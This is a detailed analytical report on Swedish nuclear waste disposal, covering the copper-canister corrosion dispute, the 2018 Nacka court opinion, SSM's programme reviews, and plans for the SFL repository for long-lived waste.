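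Lack of time turned out to be a weaker argument against studying alternatives than it seemed in 2001. A 30-year programme starting that year would have ended around 2031. SKB will probably not place the first canister at Forsmark before 2035, so Sweden could have compared the methods before then. Nobody planned for this timing, because SKB expected to have its permits within seven or eight years. By 2031 Sweden would already have licensed KBS-3 and spent a great deal on the site, so the comparison would have been useful mainly if something had gone badly wrong with KBS-3.

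A second method is useful as insurance only if a single discovery would not rule out both. Very Long Holes would have been poor insurance because it shares its barriers and materials with KBS-3. Boreholes, if they worked, would not depend on a canister lasting for 100,000 years. In its 2025 reply, Milkas said SKB had not sufficiently studied boreholes at least three kilometres deep, and it also referred SSM to Mörner's dry storage. Milkas wants SKB to abandon KBS-3 because it believes the copper canisters will corrode far too quickly. SSM does not share that view, but anyone who takes the corrosion risk seriously has a much stronger reason to want a method that does not rely on copper.

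## The dispute over copper corrosion

Since the 1980s, researchers at KTH have claimed that copper corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water. SKB chose copper for its canisters partly because, according to established chemistry, such corrosion is too slow to measure. SKB paid for experiments that contradicted the claim, but in January 2018 an environmental court declined to say which side was right. It advised the government not to allow the repository until SKB had produced more evidence about the canister, which SKB did within fifteen months. SSM has had less success through the programme reviews. Since the 2019 round it has asked for experiments that combine radiation with corrosion, and SKB is still only considering the main one.

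### How copper corrodes underground

Each canister holds about two tonnes of waste inside a copper shell five centimetres thick. SKB's safety assessment relies on the shell to contain the fuel completely for more than a million years. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM), this is why research on copper remains important even though the field is well established.

Oxygen attacks first. Crews will trap air in the tunnels when they seal them, and copper reacts with the oxygen in it to form copper oxide:

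4Cu + O₂ → 2Cu₂O

The supply is small and nothing replaces it. *Komplettering om kapselintegritet* (Hedin, Lilja and Johansson, 2019), SKB's Swedish summary of the evidence it prepared after the court's opinion, puts the copper loss at less than a millimetre.

Sulphide is the long-term threat. The groundwater at Forsmark contains a little of it, and bacteria can make more from sulphate. It turns copper into copper sulphide and releases hydrogen:

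2Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

Groundwater will keep bringing sulphide to the canister for as long as the repository exists, so the canister's life depends on how fast the sulphide arrives. The surrounding clay slows it down, and once the clay is soaked through, it is too dense for sulphide-producing bacteria to be active.

Hedin and colleagues expect at most 10⁻⁹ moles of sulphide per square metre per second at any canister. Each mole of sulphide uses up two moles of copper, and a mole of copper has a volume of 7.1 cubic centimetres. The surface therefore recedes by 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the loss is 0.00045 millimetres a year, or 45 millimetres in 100,000 years. At that rate the shell would last about 110,000 years.

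This extreme case can only happen where groundwater with very little salt has washed away so much clay that the water touches the copper. SKB expects such contact in at most about a hundred of the 6,000 deposition holes, typically after 100,000 years, and only the holes with the most sulphide and the fastest flow would reach the rate in the example. Still, the margin is not enormous, because the average supply has to stay below about a ninth of that rate for a shell to last a million years.

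The calculation also assumes that sulphide corrodes the surface evenly. In one set of laboratory tests, the deepest pits were nearly 20 times as deep as the average corrosion. Nobody has shown that this ratio would last in a repository, but if it did in the extreme case, the pits would go through the shell in less than 6,000 years. Much of the later argument was therefore about uneven corrosion.

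### The claim about oxygen-free water

According to textbook chemistry, copper can react with pure water and release hydrogen, but only until the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about 10⁻¹⁶ bar at room temperature. The pressure of hydrogen in ordinary air is billions of times higher, so in practice the reaction does not start.

Hultquist of KTH disputed this in 1986. He put copper in distilled water that had been in contact with air, tracked the hydrogen in the vessel with an electrochemical probe, and concluded that water itself was corroding the metal. Eriksen (1989) replied that thermodynamics did not allow hydrogen to form this way. Other researchers at KTH and in Switzerland also got results contradicting Hultquist's, and most people considered the matter settled. Hultquist and his later co-authors conceded that humidity disturbed the probe and that others could question its readings.

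Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark tried again with better equipment. *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007) describes two experiments, both using copper foil a tenth of a millimetre thick and a membrane of palladium, a metal that lets hydrogen through and blocks other gases.

In the first experiment, a pump on the far side of the membrane removed the hydrogen for 11,000 hours, mostly at about 20 °C. Towards the end, the copper was releasing 0.37 billionths of a gram of hydrogen per square centimetre per hour. The researchers estimated the corrosion at less than a micrometre a year. If each copper atom frees about one hydrogen atom, as the compound they proposed implies, the rate is roughly 0.2 micrometres a year, or about two centimetres in 100,000 years if it never slowed.

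In the second, the membrane separated two closed steel compartments, each with a pressure gauge. The copper first used up the trapped oxygen, and the researchers began to detect hydrogen after about 1,350 hours. At 73 °C the hydrogen pressure levelled off at around one millibar, some 2,000 times its pressure in the atmosphere. The foil gained 1.5 milligrams, but only 0.8 milligrams of oxygen gas had been available, so the researchers concluded that the rest came from the water. The same apparatus without copper produced no measurable hydrogen.

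Szakálos and colleagues explained the results with an unknown compound of copper, oxygen and hydrogen. In its simplest form, with one atom of each, the reaction would be:

Cu + H₂O → HCuO + H

The evidence for the compound was the weakest part of the paper. The researchers detected the extra hydrogen in the corrosion layer by mass spectrometry, but X-ray diffraction showed only ordinary copper oxides, somewhat distorted. They suggested that the hydrogen sat in an "unusual" position inside the oxide crystals.

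Whether the reaction matters in a repository depends largely on whether the hydrogen escapes, because the reaction stops if hydrogen stays near the copper and its pressure rises to about a millibar. Szakálos and colleagues argued that most materials let hydrogen through more easily than oxygen, so the hydrogen would leak out and react with oxygen elsewhere, and the copper would keep corroding. They also answered the objection that native copper has survived in rock for geological periods. They wrote that it occurs in only a few places, which may have had unusually high levels of hydrogen or very little water.

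Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues concluded in *Water Corrodes Copper* (2009) that a canister might need more than a metre of copper to last 100,000 years. They based this on samples that had been in water for between 20 hours and 333 years. SKB reviewed the literature from 1986 onwards and called the mechanism unproven. It argued that even if the corrosion did occur, it would quickly stop in a repository. It later used the KTH researchers' own data to calculate a loss of about a millimetre in a million years at repository temperatures. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Temperature may account for some of the gap, because the canister surface will peak at about 95 °C and cool to 20 °C within 10,000 years.

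### Looking for the hydrogen again

SKB commissioned two larger studies. A group at Uppsala University essentially repeated the palladium experiment under stricter control of the copper, the water and the surrounding gas. It first measured how much hydrogen the apparatus gave off without copper, then added copper and found no increase. The group also looked for dissolved or deposited copper on the sample, in the water and on the glass, and found far less than the KTH results implied.

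In the other study, at the laboratory company Micans in Gothenburg, researchers sealed pieces of copper in test tubes with oxygen-free water and a pocket of nitrogen, and sampled the gas at intervals. Three of the pieces were foils of the same grade and from the same supplier as those in KTH's long experiment. One was carefully cleaned, another was heated to 400 °C, and the third was left as delivered because the KTH group had reported using untreated foil. All three tubes reached between 0.1 and 0.2 millibar of hydrogen, about the same as a tube without copper.

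One sample, SKB's own canister copper in plates two millimetres thick, did release clearly more hydrogen than the background. But it released as much in a tube that contained only nitrogen, and heating it in a vacuum for an hour stopped the release. The hydrogen had therefore been in the metal since it was made. This explains SKB's odd result but probably not KTH's, because KTH's foils were a twentieth as thick and would release too little hydrogen to measure by this method.

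Experiments in Finland with the Micans method gave the same results. Other researchers at KTH spent several years looking for the unknown compound, in theory and in the laboratory, and found no stable candidate. SSM also had the claim examined and published *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water*, which covers both of the 2007 experiments as well as the evidence from natural copper deposits.

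The KTH side maintained its position. In *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2*, Hultquist, Graham and colleagues reported hydrogen pressures over 19,000 hours and a corrosion product that contained hydrogen.

The negative results are more convincing because they come from several laboratories and two different methods, one of them applied to the same grade of copper as KTH's. SKB paid for the two main studies, which is a reason for caution but does not explain why the Uppsala group found no corrosion products. The source of the hydrogen in the KTH apparatus remains unexplained. SKB says the KTH researchers answered its questions only briefly and in general terms, so exactly how they ran the experiments is still partly unclear.

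### The court's five doubts

SKB needed both a permit under the Environmental Code and a licence under the Act on Nuclear Activities. The Land and Environment Court at Nacka prepared the environmental case for the government and held its main hearing in autumn 2017, with Szakálos and colleagues among SKB's opponents.

The court gave its opinion on 23 January 2018. According to Nacka tingsrätt's *Sammanfattning av yttrande* (2018), it found SKB's investigation thorough and accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment. Its main objection was to the canister. SKB would have to show that the repository met the Code's requirements despite the remaining uncertainty about:

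- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting, in which sulphide eats deeply into a few spots while a protective film covers the rest of the surface
- stress corrosion, in which sulphide and tension in the metal together open cracks
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the copper and weakens it
- the effect of the fuel's radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement

The court also wanted SKB to address how the "sauna effect" could affect pitting and stress corrosion. Groundwater might evaporate against the hot canister and leave its salts there, including sulphide.

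The court took no position on which theory of copper corrosion in oxygen-free water was more credible. It noted that scientists disagreed, that the corrosion could be considerably faster than SKB thought, and that this might determine how long the canisters lasted. It also could not rule out that stress corrosion would cause a considerable number of canisters to fail within 100,000 years.

The court was this strict because of the standard of proof. It required a full investigation of the first 1,000 years. For 100,000 years and beyond, it accepted small uncertainties, but it judged that the five uncertainties together were significant and that SKB had not fully included them in its calculations. It also held that research planned for after the government's decision could not count.

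SSM, which had reviewed the same canister, recommended approval under both laws. SSM (2018) told the government that international practice relies on several barriers because nobody can be completely certain about any single one over such long periods. It added that some questions about corrosion would probably always remain open, whether the canister was made of copper or another material.

The court and SSM differed mostly over timing. The court took many of its technical points from SSM, which considered stress corrosion in sulphide the most important uncertainty and had identified two situations in which sulphide levels might rise high enough for pitting. SSM could leave such points to the safety reports it would review later, but the court had only one occasion to decide and would not base its approval on future work. The court's doubt about oxygen-free water, though, came from the dispute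 between the parties, and the outside researchers had the most effect on this question.

In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, managing director Eva Halldén conceded that the company had been unable to fully answer the court's questions about the copper canister. Szakalos (2018), in *Analys av kärnbränsleförvarsfrågan efter mark-och miljödomstolens yttrande till regeringen*, told the ministry that the court would allow the repository if SKB investigated the corrosion questions "with a favourable outcome". The court's wording was somewhat less strict, since it allowed uncertainties to remain as long as SKB could show that the repository met the requirements despite them.

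### What SKB added in 2019

SKB gave its evidence to the government on 4 April 2019, according to Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG, three environmental organisations that commented on it. The main report cites nearly 200 studies. Its evidence on oxygen-free water came from the Uppsala and Micans experiments, some of which SKB first published in 2018. The report also included new tests on sulphide.

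SKB argued that true pitting can begin only if a film of copper sulphide is compact and stops further corrosion. Researchers had produced such films only by applying a voltage to the copper and rotating the sample to bring more sulphide to it. Other studies had reported protective films without these steps, but SKB argued that some of them used circular reasoning, because they interpreted their data with a model that holds only if the film is protective.

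In three new studies, SKB exposed copper to sulphide solution, to sulphide gas and to sulphate-reducing bacteria. The solution caused the shallow pits mentioned earlier, at most 0.006 millimetres deep, at sulphide concentrations slightly above the highest expected at Forsmark. The gas only roughened the surface. The bacteria caused pits when the solution was rich in nutrients but not when it resembled groundwater. SKB could not rule out such mild pitting in the few holes that might lose their clay, so it added the effect to its risk calculation.

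Laboratories had disagreed about stress corrosion for a decade. A Japanese group reported small surface cracks in 2007–2008. A Toronto group tried to reproduce them under aggressive conditions and found none. In tests that SSM commissioned at Studsvik, researchers slowly pulled tapered copper rods in a sulphide solution at ten times the highest concentration expected at Forsmark and saw cracks up to 0.05 millimetres deep. At a tenth of that strength they saw only small defects, which they attributed to a cause other than stress corrosion.

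The Swedish institute KIMAB repeated the Japanese and Studsvik tests for SKB. The metal stretched before it broke, which suggests that the cracks had not weakened it. SKB concluded that sulphide had attacked the boundaries between the copper's crystal grains and that the attack stops as corrosion products block the supply of sulphide. It also calculated that the laboratory tests that produced cracks had supplied sulphide at least 1,000 times faster than any canister would receive it.

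The risk of embrittlement depended partly on how the canister was welded. The court had noted streaks of oxide in the welds that seal it, and hydrogen can embrittle copper by reacting with oxide to form steam inside the metal. SKB showed that welding in a gas almost free of oxygen kept the oxide low enough to prevent this.

SKB also used field tests in the Äspö laboratory, where it had buried copper and heated clay for years. Neither the Prototype Repository nor the LOT test, once dug up, showed signs of the salt build-up that the sauna effect would cause. The MiniCan test was harder to interpret. Szakálos and colleagues saw stress cracks in microscope pictures of its copper, while SKB believed the cracks probably came from making the samples. The court had not been able to dismiss the stress-crack interpretation. A field test comes closer to repository conditions than a beaker experiment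 does, but a crack that appears after several years underground is hard to trace to one cause.

SKB's case on sulphide depends largely on how little of it reaches the copper. The large margins hold only if the clay behaves as SKB expects, and the company has good reasons to expect this, including new models of how slowly gas moves through half-dry clay. Tests on copper alone cannot resolve doubts about those models. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the main result of the safety assessment was unchanged. SSM gave the government its view of the new evidence, and the government licensed the repository in January 2022.

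### SSM's position in March 2026

In its review of the 2025 programme, SSM describes copper corrosion as well understood, with some detailed questions remaining. It finds that the uncertainties give no reason to question the canister's protective capability, though more research could increase confidence in the safety assessment. *Yttrande om Fud-program 2025* (2025), the reply from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (KVA), takes much the same view, calling the state of knowledge good and further studies clearly justified.

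SSM nevertheless asked for specific work on the fuel's radiation, which passes through the shell and may alter the copper while also breaking up water molecules outside. In its review of the 2019 programme, SSM asked for experiments on copper of the relevant composition that combined high radiation, water and high temperature. In its review of the 2022 programme, it proposed studying radiation and sulphide corrosion at the same time. SKB now intends to test the phosphorus-alloyed copper it will use, and to find out whether radiation can form nitrogen compounds that cause stress corrosion. SSM welcomed the nitrogen study but thought it at least as important to irradiate copper samples in water. SKB says only that it is considering this.

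The newest dispute is about substances that enter the metal instead of reacting at its surface. According to SSM, Yue and colleagues published results in 2023 showing corrosive substances penetrating copper. Hedin and colleagues at SKB replied the same year that the penetration slows as it gets deeper, so it would be marginal even over very long periods.

The principle behind that reply is sound. When a substance diffuses into a solid, its depth grows with the square root of time, so going ten times as deep takes a hundred times as long. But the result still depends heavily on the starting figure. At constant temperature, a substance that penetrated a thousandth of a millimetre in a month would be about 3.5 millimetres deep after a million years. One that penetrated a hundredth of a millimetre in a month would be about 35 millimetres deep, most of the way through the shell. Penetration is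 not the same as lost copper, and the repository cools, but SKB needs a reliable measurement before it can call the effect marginal.

SSM called SKB's objections substantial but pointed out that the company had not had access to the experiments it was criticising. It therefore considered it important for SKB to run its own equivalent study. The Finnish institute VTT once reported that sulphide moved quickly into copper, but its researchers later traced the result to the way they had prepared their samples. An independent repeat of the disputed experiments could expose a similar error or confirm the finding.

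In the consultation round, KTH cited its work with other research organisations and said that copper did not offer satisfactory long-term safety as a canister material. It complained that SKB's 2025 programme included none of its new observations and no planned study related to them, although KTH had published and presented the results internationally. The complaint is partly right. SKB does plan to study how hydrogen enters copper and how sulphide corrosion creates gaps in the metal's crystal structure, which seem at least related. The 2023 journal reply shows that SKB knew of the work by Yue and colleagues. But SKB should also have addressed the results in the programme, where the regulator and other reviewers could ask what it meant to do about them.

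### Which forum moved SKB

KVA says that the criticism of copper led to an extensive research programme from 2019. That date fits the court's opinion, but SKB had begun a series of investigations in the late 2000s, soon after the 2007 paper, while it was preparing its licence application. The Uppsala experiments had already been presented at the court hearing, and the KIMAB tests began around 2016, during the licensing review. The paper and the coming application therefore seem to have prompted the experiments.

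The court listed five points that SKB had to address before it could have its permit, and fourteen months later SKB had done so. The court also gave the critics a standing that they lacked in the programme review, where SSM can summarise KTH's comments and agree or disagree with them. In the licence case, SKB had to face its opponents in front of judges who treated an unresolved scientific dispute as the applicant's responsibility.

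This pressure also had limits, because a licence case ends, and the government had issued this licence before Yue and colleagues published. Since then, the programme review has been the regular place for outside researchers to raise new findings, alongside SSM's supervision of the licensed facility. The review seems to sustain a broad research effort. In the latest programme, KVA counted 19 publications on corrosion and 23 on canister materials from 2022 to 2025, though SKB also needs such work for the safety reports that SSM must approve.

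The review has been less effective at getting SKB to run experiments it did not choose itself. Stockholms universitet found the 2025 programme too brief to show how far SKB had taken account of the Council for Nuclear Waste's comments on corrosion, made on the previous programme. SSM, however, was satisfied that SKB had met the government's condition on those comments. In March 2026 SSM proposed no condition on copper, so SKB would not have to run the irradiation tests in water or repeat the study by Yue and colleagues.

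## The repository for long-lived waste

SKB plans to grout the waste meant for SFL into steel tanks and other containers, without copper canisters, then put these in two vaults about 500 metres down and fill the vaults with concrete or clay. The first design dates from 1982, but SKB still has no site and does not expect to open the repository until the 2050s. SSM and its predecessors have asked several times for firmer plans, which SKB has been slow to supply.

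### Reactor parts and research waste

SFL will take about 16,000 cubic metres of waste, according to *SFL concept study* (Elfwing, Evins and colleagues, 2013). Most of it already exists. About a third comes from the nuclear power plants and is mainly metal that sat in or near a reactor core, such as control rods and some of the pressure vessels. Neutrons from the core turned stable atoms in the steel into long-lived radioactive ones. Most of the rest comes from early Swedish nuclear research and is stored at Studsvik. Smaller amounts come from hospitals, industry and other research.

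Brandefelt, Hedström and colleagues (2019), in *Post-closure safety for a proposed repository concept for SFL*, estimated that the reactor parts will hold 98% of the radioactivity when SKB seals the repository. Most of this comes from nickel-63 and cobalt-60, which decay fairly quickly, so only about 1% of it will be left after a thousand years. The Studsvik waste starts with about a fiftieth as much radioactivity, but mostly from technetium-99 and chlorine-36, which have half-lives of 211,000 and 301,000 years. After a thousand years, the two should hold roughly similar amounts.

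SKB knows much less about the Studsvik waste than about the reactor parts. It based its estimate on a fairly small number of radiation measurements and surface samples, and worked out the rest from assumed ratios between substances. SKB left out the volume of waste from the European Spallation Source, a research facility in southern Sweden, because too little was known about it.

### Why the rock matters more over time

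The reactor parts will go into a vault filled with concrete. Concrete makes the water around it alkaline, which slows the corrosion of steel, and most of the radioactive atoms can escape only as the steel corrodes. The Studsvik waste will go into a separate vault lined with bentonite, the clay SKB will also use around the copper canisters. Water hardly flows through the clay, so dissolved substances can cross it only by diffusion, which is very slow.

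These barriers are meant only to slow the release, unlike a copper canister, which is meant to prevent it. Groundwater gradually dissolves calcium from the concrete, making it more porous. The clay minerals may change, and meltwater from a future ice sheet could wash some of the clay away. In its 2026 review, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM) concluded that the rock will provide a growing share of the protection as the barriers degrade. It therefore considered the choice of site more important for SFL than for a repository for short-lived waste.

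In SKB's calculations, the vaults held back more radioactive material than the rock did. More than 90% of the carbon-14 decayed before it could leave either vault, but only about 40% of the chlorine-36 did, because it decays slowly and barely binds to cement or clay. The rock mattered mostly because it controlled how much water flowed past the vaults. The same concrete and clay work much better at a site with little flowing water.

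### From the first design to the 2019 evaluation

The 1982 design and a more detailed one from 1993 appeared in reports on the cost of the waste system. In 1999, SKB published a preliminary safety assessment of a simplified design, with the waste in concrete enclosures about 300 metres down, surrounded by crushed rock. The assessment found that safety depended heavily on the water flow at the site, and that SKB needed better estimates of chlorine-36 and molybdenum-93, two substances that contributed most to the radiation dose.

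The regulators SKI and SSI reviewed the assessment in 2001, with help from an international team. They concluded that SKB still had to do a great deal of research to know as much about this repository as about the one for spent fuel. According to Elfwing and colleagues, the regulators found SKB's arguments for the design "neither fully accounted for nor sufficiently well thought-out" and recommended comparing it with other designs.

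Between 2011 and 2013, SKB set aside its earlier plans and compared ways for Sweden to handle the waste. It first ruled out ideas such as sea dumping, then considered eight designs and the option of doing nothing. The designs included deep boreholes, a version of KBS-3 and a repository drained of water. Elfwing and colleagues proposed the present combination of a concrete vault and a clay vault, with a safety assessment to follow in 2014–2016. In another report from the project, SKB noted that major uncertainties remained about the contents and form of the waste.

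The assessment came out in September 2019, with that year's programme. SKB called it a safety evaluation because it was not meant to satisfy all the rules for a licence application. SKB had no site, so it used data from Laxemar, the place it had rejected for spent fuel. The main calculation assumed that today's climate would last for a million years.

The regulatory limit on risk corresponds to a dose of 14 microsieverts a year, against about 1,000 from typical background radiation in Sweden. Both vaults exceeded the limit in the main calculation. Brandefelt and colleagues then varied the assumptions to see what would bring the doses down:

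| Vault | Changes that would bring the dose below the limit |
|---|---|
| Concrete, for reactor parts | Ten times less groundwater flow |
| Clay, for Studsvik waste | A hundred times less groundwater flow, or less than a tenth of the estimated amounts of the most important substances |

Better concrete or slower steel corrosion would also help the first vault. A site under the sea would reduce the flow to a hundredth, but it would have to stay submerged for about 50,000 years to protect the concrete vault and for hundreds of thousands of years to protect the clay one.

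The excess is less alarming than it sounds, because the highest doses came from assuming that people would drain a mire where the leaking substances had collected in the peat, and then grow food on it. Doses varied by several orders of magnitude among the places where the groundwater might reach the surface, and the mire was among the worst. However, the evaluation left out earthquakes, and SKB did not calculate how far the clay might deteriorate. The conclusion that the design has the "potential" to meet the rules under suitable conditions is fair, but it depends on a site and a waste inventory that SKB does not yet have. SSM published a review by external experts of the evaluation in May 2021 (SSM, 2021), which gave SKB more than a year to use it before the next programme.

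### The 2022 and 2025 programmes

SKB gave SFL a lower priority in the 2022 programme. It kept working to find out what the older waste contains but postponed its other plans for SFL by some years. SSM's *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2022* (2023) found that SKB had recognised the need to develop the vaults further but had not said how or when it would do so. SSM asked for siting factors specific to SFL that separated requirements from preferences. It also wanted SKB to start reporting its work on the clay vault as early as possible, because that vault poses its own problems.

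In 2026 SSM found SKB's 2025 account of SFL essentially the same as the one from 2022. The plan had not changed, but SSM found it hard to identify what SKB had achieved since then on the waste inventory and the preliminary acceptance criteria, which SKB said it had focused on. SSM said the needs it had identified in the previous round, for clearer siting factors and a clearer process for narrowing down the sites, essentially remained.

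This is hard to reconcile with SSM's opinion to the government, sent the same day, which said that SKB had taken account of earlier comments in all essential respects. SSM was presumably judging the whole programme, most of which concerns other facilities. But the government's 2023 conditions did not name SFL, so only the general instruction to consider SSM's comments covered it. SKB could satisfy that instruction while leaving the main criticisms of SFL unresolved.

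Under the 2025 programme, construction would start in the mid-2040s, and disposal would start in the 2050s and last about ten years. These dates depend on SKB choosing a site it already knows from its search for a spent fuel repository, such as Forsmark, the Laxemar area or one of the areas it drilled in earlier decades. SKB expects to open the repository later if it has to investigate a new site more extensively. It intends to reuse the four groups of siting factors from the spent fuel search, which date from the 1994 supplement.

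SSM accepted the four groups but was concerned that SKB knows far more about Forsmark and Laxemar than about anywhere else, which makes a fair comparison difficult and could narrow the choice too early. SSM wanted SKB to look for the most suitable site, given social and economic limits, and to present its factors and process before deciding how much investigation remained. The Kalmar county board added that SKB might need new studies of future climate if it chose a site other than Forsmark or the Simpevarp peninsula.

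Östhammar municipality asked for clearer progress on SFL and a higher priority for it. It accepted that SKB had to choose between projects, but saw a risk that the opening would be delayed well beyond the 2050s. It also complained about storage, because under current plans dismantling will have begun at every nuclear power plant before SFL opens, and the waste will have to be stored in the meantime. The programme says that steel tanks from Barsebäck will move to "another" interim store so that the authorities can release the old plant site, but does not name the store.

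### Acceptance criteria

Acceptance criteria are the rules a waste package must meet before it can go into a repository. They can limit radioactive content, liquids, materials that swell or give off gas, and substances that help radioactive atoms dissolve, such as cellulose, the main material in paper and cotton. In 2019, SKB assumed that cellulose's breakdown products would make technetium-99 bind 10,000 times less strongly to the materials in the clay vault.

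SKB cannot write these rules until it knows more about the waste. It says it also needs this knowledge to develop containers and treatment methods and to design the vaults. Work on the reactor parts is further along, since SKB already has criteria for storing core components at Oskarshamn and drew them up with a concrete vault in mind. The Studsvik waste is harder because its composition varies and the records don't make clear whether some of it contains liquids or reactive chemicals.

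According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM), work on preliminary criteria for SFL will continue under the 2025 programme, but the section on acceptance criteria contains no plans for new research. The section on radioactive content reports no work to characterise the long-lived waste at Studsvik. SSM told SKB and the waste producers to make the work concrete so that it would not become a bottleneck.

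Some decisions cannot wait until the 2050s. The waste producers have to pack waste now, and SSM has long asked SKB which containers SFL will use, to avoid repacking the waste later. SKB answered in 2025 that it would monitor the need for new containers, which SSM called insufficient. SSM also wanted to know what the reactor owners were doing to limit molybdenum alloys near the core. Neutrons hitting these alloys produce molybdenum-93, one of the substances that pushed the calculated doses over the limit, so the owners can still reduce the amount that forms while the reactors run.

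### The condition proposed for 2028

The condition that Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten proposed, which the government may or may not have adopted, would have SKB present three things when it consults the authority on SFL before the 2028 programme:

- the measures it plans for further technical development
- a strategy and criteria for choosing a site
- further work on the acceptance criteria

SKB plans to start searching for a site after the 2028 programme and before the next one in 2031, so the 2028 review is the last chance to question the siting criteria before SKB starts using them. Even if the government decides as quickly as it did on the 2025 programme, SKB will not have an answer until the summer of 2029. In the 1990s the government asked for siting criteria when SKB was already talking to the municipality of Storuman. Consultation before the 2028 programme would let SSM object while SKB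 is still writing the criteria.

The condition would not oblige SKB to reach any particular result. A similar requirement from 2023 concerned how SKB should report research on licensed facilities. SKB responded by holding three information meetings with SSM, and SSM was satisfied. Meetings suited a question about the form of a report, but they would be a poor substitute for site criteria or measurements of old waste.

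### Can a review hasten work without a deadline?

Sections 10 to 12 of the Act set no date for opening a repository. SKB can postpone a step from one programme to the next and still comply, as it did in 2022. It had good reasons to put SFL last. Spent fuel is far more radioactive than the waste meant for SFL, and SKB expects to learn about barriers it can use in SFL by building the other two repositories. SKB may also lack staff. SSM complained that the 2025 programme did not explain how SKB would staff SFL's development and licensing while building everything else.

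The planned closure of Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 in 2045 is the nearest thing to a deadline for SFL. SSM wants the long-lived waste from these last reactors to go straight into SFL without interim storage. This would give SKB a reason to keep to its schedule, but SSM has only stated it as an aim, and the date would move if the owners ran the reactors for longer than planned. More interim storage would also make it easier to delay SFL.

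The reviews have influenced what SKB studied more than how quickly it worked. SKB compared other designs, as the regulators had asked in 2001, but it started ten years after the request. By 1999 it knew it needed better estimates of chlorine-36 and molybdenum-93, and both were still among the main uncertainties in 2019. No review seems to have made SKB characterise the waste faster, though some of the waste is hard to examine and a tighter schedule might not have helped much.

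SSM could make delays easier to see by asking for dated intermediate targets, such as how much of the Studsvik waste SKB will have characterised by 2031. If SKB missed one, the next review would show it, even if the planned opening date had not changed. The proposed condition does not require such targets, but SSM could raise them in the consultation.

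## What the programme covers after disposal facilities are licensed

SKB now has government licences for the spent fuel repository and for the extension of SFR, so only SFL still lacks one. In its 2025 programme, SKB cut much of the detail about research for the licensed facilities. SSM accepted the change and declined to judge the substance of what SKB wrote about those facilities. Stockholm University and two government agencies objected that the change made the programme harder to review.

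### The new form of 2016

The programme's emphasis began to shift before SKB had either licence. When the government approved the 2013 programme, it demanded that future programmes be clearer and better structured, and that SKB explain in them how it planned, justified and evaluated its research in light of the legal requirements. SKB's *Research programme in a new form* describes how the company responded in 2016. The first of three parts, which was longer than before, set out SKB's plans for the whole waste system, the second covered research and technology for the next few years, and the third dealt with decommissioning. SKB tied every activity to the series of decisions through which it develops a facility and brings it into operation.

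Decommissioning got its own part of the programme because the owners had decided to close the oldest reactors at Oskarshamn and Ringhals earlier than planned. New forecasts from the power companies also raised questions about where to store the fuel and other waste in the meantime. SKB also expected to develop technology in more detail, including how to manufacture, install and inspect the parts of a repository. SSM was still reviewing SKB's applications for the spent fuel repository and the SFR extension.

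By 2025 SKB had both licences. According to passages that Stockholms universitet quotes from the programme, SKB thought its scope should shrink as planned facilities became licensed ones under SSM's supervision, and considered it inappropriate to keep reporting detailed plans and results. The company's own work had also changed. It no longer intends to use the Äspö laboratory, is moving its water chemistry laboratory to Forsmark, and in 2024 signed a five-year contract to weld bases onto copper canisters for Posiva, which is responsible for disposing of Finland's spent fuel. Chalmers University of Technology noted the shift towards construction and urged that Sweden keep its expertise and the quality of its nuclear waste research.

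### Why SSM draws a line at the licence

In its 2026 review, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM) distinguishes two research duties. Section 11 of the Act on Nuclear Activities applies to the reactor owners, and SSM reads it as covering the research they need to develop the remaining parts of the waste system. SSM's own regulations require the licence holder of each facility to do the research needed to keep it safe, including after closure. The programme fulfils only the section 11 duty. SSM describes the programme as mainly a strategic tool for reviewing plans while the owners are still developing them.

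Once the government has licensed a facility, SSM supervises it directly. At each of the three stages that need an approved safety report, SKB has to show that the facility meets the requirements in practice. SKB is building the SFR extension, SSM is reviewing the preliminary safety report for the spent fuel repository, and SKB is preparing the corresponding application for the plant that will put the fuel into canisters. An opinion on this work in the programme review could prejudge decisions that SSM will later have to make with fuller evidence.

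So far this procedure has depended on conditions that the government normally attaches to each licence. The Swedish Government's bill *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (5 March 2026) would add it to the Act as a new section 9 a. A licence holder would notify SSM before each step and wait for its decision. Facilities whose licences already contain approval conditions, such as the spent fuel repository, would stay under those conditions.

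The reasoning is sound as far as SSM's own role goes. A safety report is far more detailed than a chapter in the programme, and SSM can hold up construction by refusing to approve the report, which is a stronger power than any in section 12.

The legal basis for reporting less is weaker. Section 12 makes no exception for licensed facilities. A brief account of them may meet its requirement for an overview, but seems less likely to meet its requirement for a detailed six-year plan. Government inquiries in 2019 and 2025 proposed adding an exception, which would hardly have been necessary if the Act already contained one. According to the later inquiry, Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, the programme need not cover licensed facilities because SSM will follow them through supervision. The programme would still cover research on matters that outlast the licensing steps, such as preserving information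 after a repository has closed. SKB and SSM have therefore moved some way towards an exemption that Parliament has not adopted.

### What SSM still commented on

SSM declined to assess the substance ("i sak") of SKB's account of the SFR extension, or of its account of the spent fuel repository and the encapsulation plant. It found both accounts brief but thought they contributed to the openness that the law is meant to achieve. SSM's review covers the two accounts in little more than a page. It gives much more space to the research behind the licensed facilities, with about fourteen pages on spent fuel and its canister alone, including requests for new experiments on copper.

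In practice, SSM comments on what SKB needs to find out about copper or clay, and not on how SKB will build and commission the facilities. The two are hard to separate, because SSM's view of what still needs to be learned about copper also bears on the safety report it is reviewing at the same time.

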